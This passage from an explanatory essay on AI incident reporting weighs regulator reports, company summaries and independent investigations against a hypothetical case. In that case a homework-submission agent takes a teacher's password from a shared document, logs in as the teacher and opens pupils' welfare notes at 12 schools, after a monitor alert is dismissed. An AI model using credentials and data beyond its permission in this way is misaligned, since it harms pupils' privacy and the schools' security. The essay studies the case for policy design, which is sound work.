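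It is reasonable to suspect OpenAI of self-interest, but a rule can benefit its sponsor and still reduce incidents. Legislators could ease the burden on smaller developers with shared monitoring tools or more time to comply, and could add the duties OpenAI didn't request. If OpenAI then supported independent investigations and reports on its internal failures, the charge of self-interest would be much weaker.

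### One incident under three designs

Suppose the company that makes the homework helper adds an agent that submits finished worksheets to schools' websites. At one school the submission page stops working. The agent finds a teacher's password in a shared document, logs in as the teacher and marks the worksheet as received. While looking for the right page, it also opens welfare notes about several pupils.

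Over three weeks the agent does this at 12 of the 400 schools that use it. A monitor raises an alert after the third school, but an engineer dismisses it as a login error, and the agent breaks in at nine more. A teacher eventually notices a strange login and complains. The agent has read notes on 30 pupils, but nobody finds evidence that it passed them on.

The agent's maker had instructed it never to leave a task unfinished. The underlying model had also learned in training that finding a way around an obstacle earned a reward. The maker knows about its instructions but can't see how another company trained the model.

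| | Report to a regulator only | Company summary | Independent investigation and public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First useful account | After 15 days | After a month | Basic facts after a month, full report after four |
| The dismissed alert | Emerges if officials ask | Company may omit it | Investigators find it in the logs |
| The model's training | Officials may suspect it | Company can only guess | Investigators can test it if they get access |
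| Who learns | Officials | Anyone | Anyone |
| Main cost | Officials' time | Writing and legal review | Staff, computing and months of work |

If the report went only to the regulator, officials could see the technical details and act quickly. They might also spot a connection if two other companies had reported similar behaviour by agents using the same model. But the other schools wouldn't learn about the incident unless officials or another law required the maker to tell them. Almost nothing would change if the regulator had no time to read the report.

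A company summary would reach the schools and other developers directly. The maker might write that its agent "accessed information outside its task at a small number of schools" and that it had corrected the instructions. Both statements would be true, but a reader wouldn't know that an alert could have prevented nine of the 12 break-ins, or that correcting the instructions might not solve the problem. A fixed format with fields for the number of schools, the date of the first alert and the response to it would make the summary far more useful.

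Independent investigators could find both causes if they had access to both companies. They could run the agent with the old and new instructions on 200 broken submission pages. If it took a password on 60 pages with the old instructions and on 24 with the new ones, the maker's correction would have reduced failures by 60% but left a 12% failure rate. They could then test other products built on the same model. Their public report could include these results without explaining how the agent found the passwords.

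An outside investigation would give the best account but take the longest. Four investigators paid $20,000 a month each would cost $320,000 over four months, before computing costs. A small company might not survive that bill, and paying it could give the company influence over the investigators. It would be better for a public body to pay, perhaps through a levy on large developers, when the cause might affect many products.

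The three designs would work better in sequence for this incident. The maker should tell the regulator and the 12 schools within days, then publish a short summary in a standard format. Officials should order an independent investigation if the corrected agent still takes passwords, or if other companies report the same behaviour. In the meantime, the maker could switch off automatic submission and let pupils send in their own homework.
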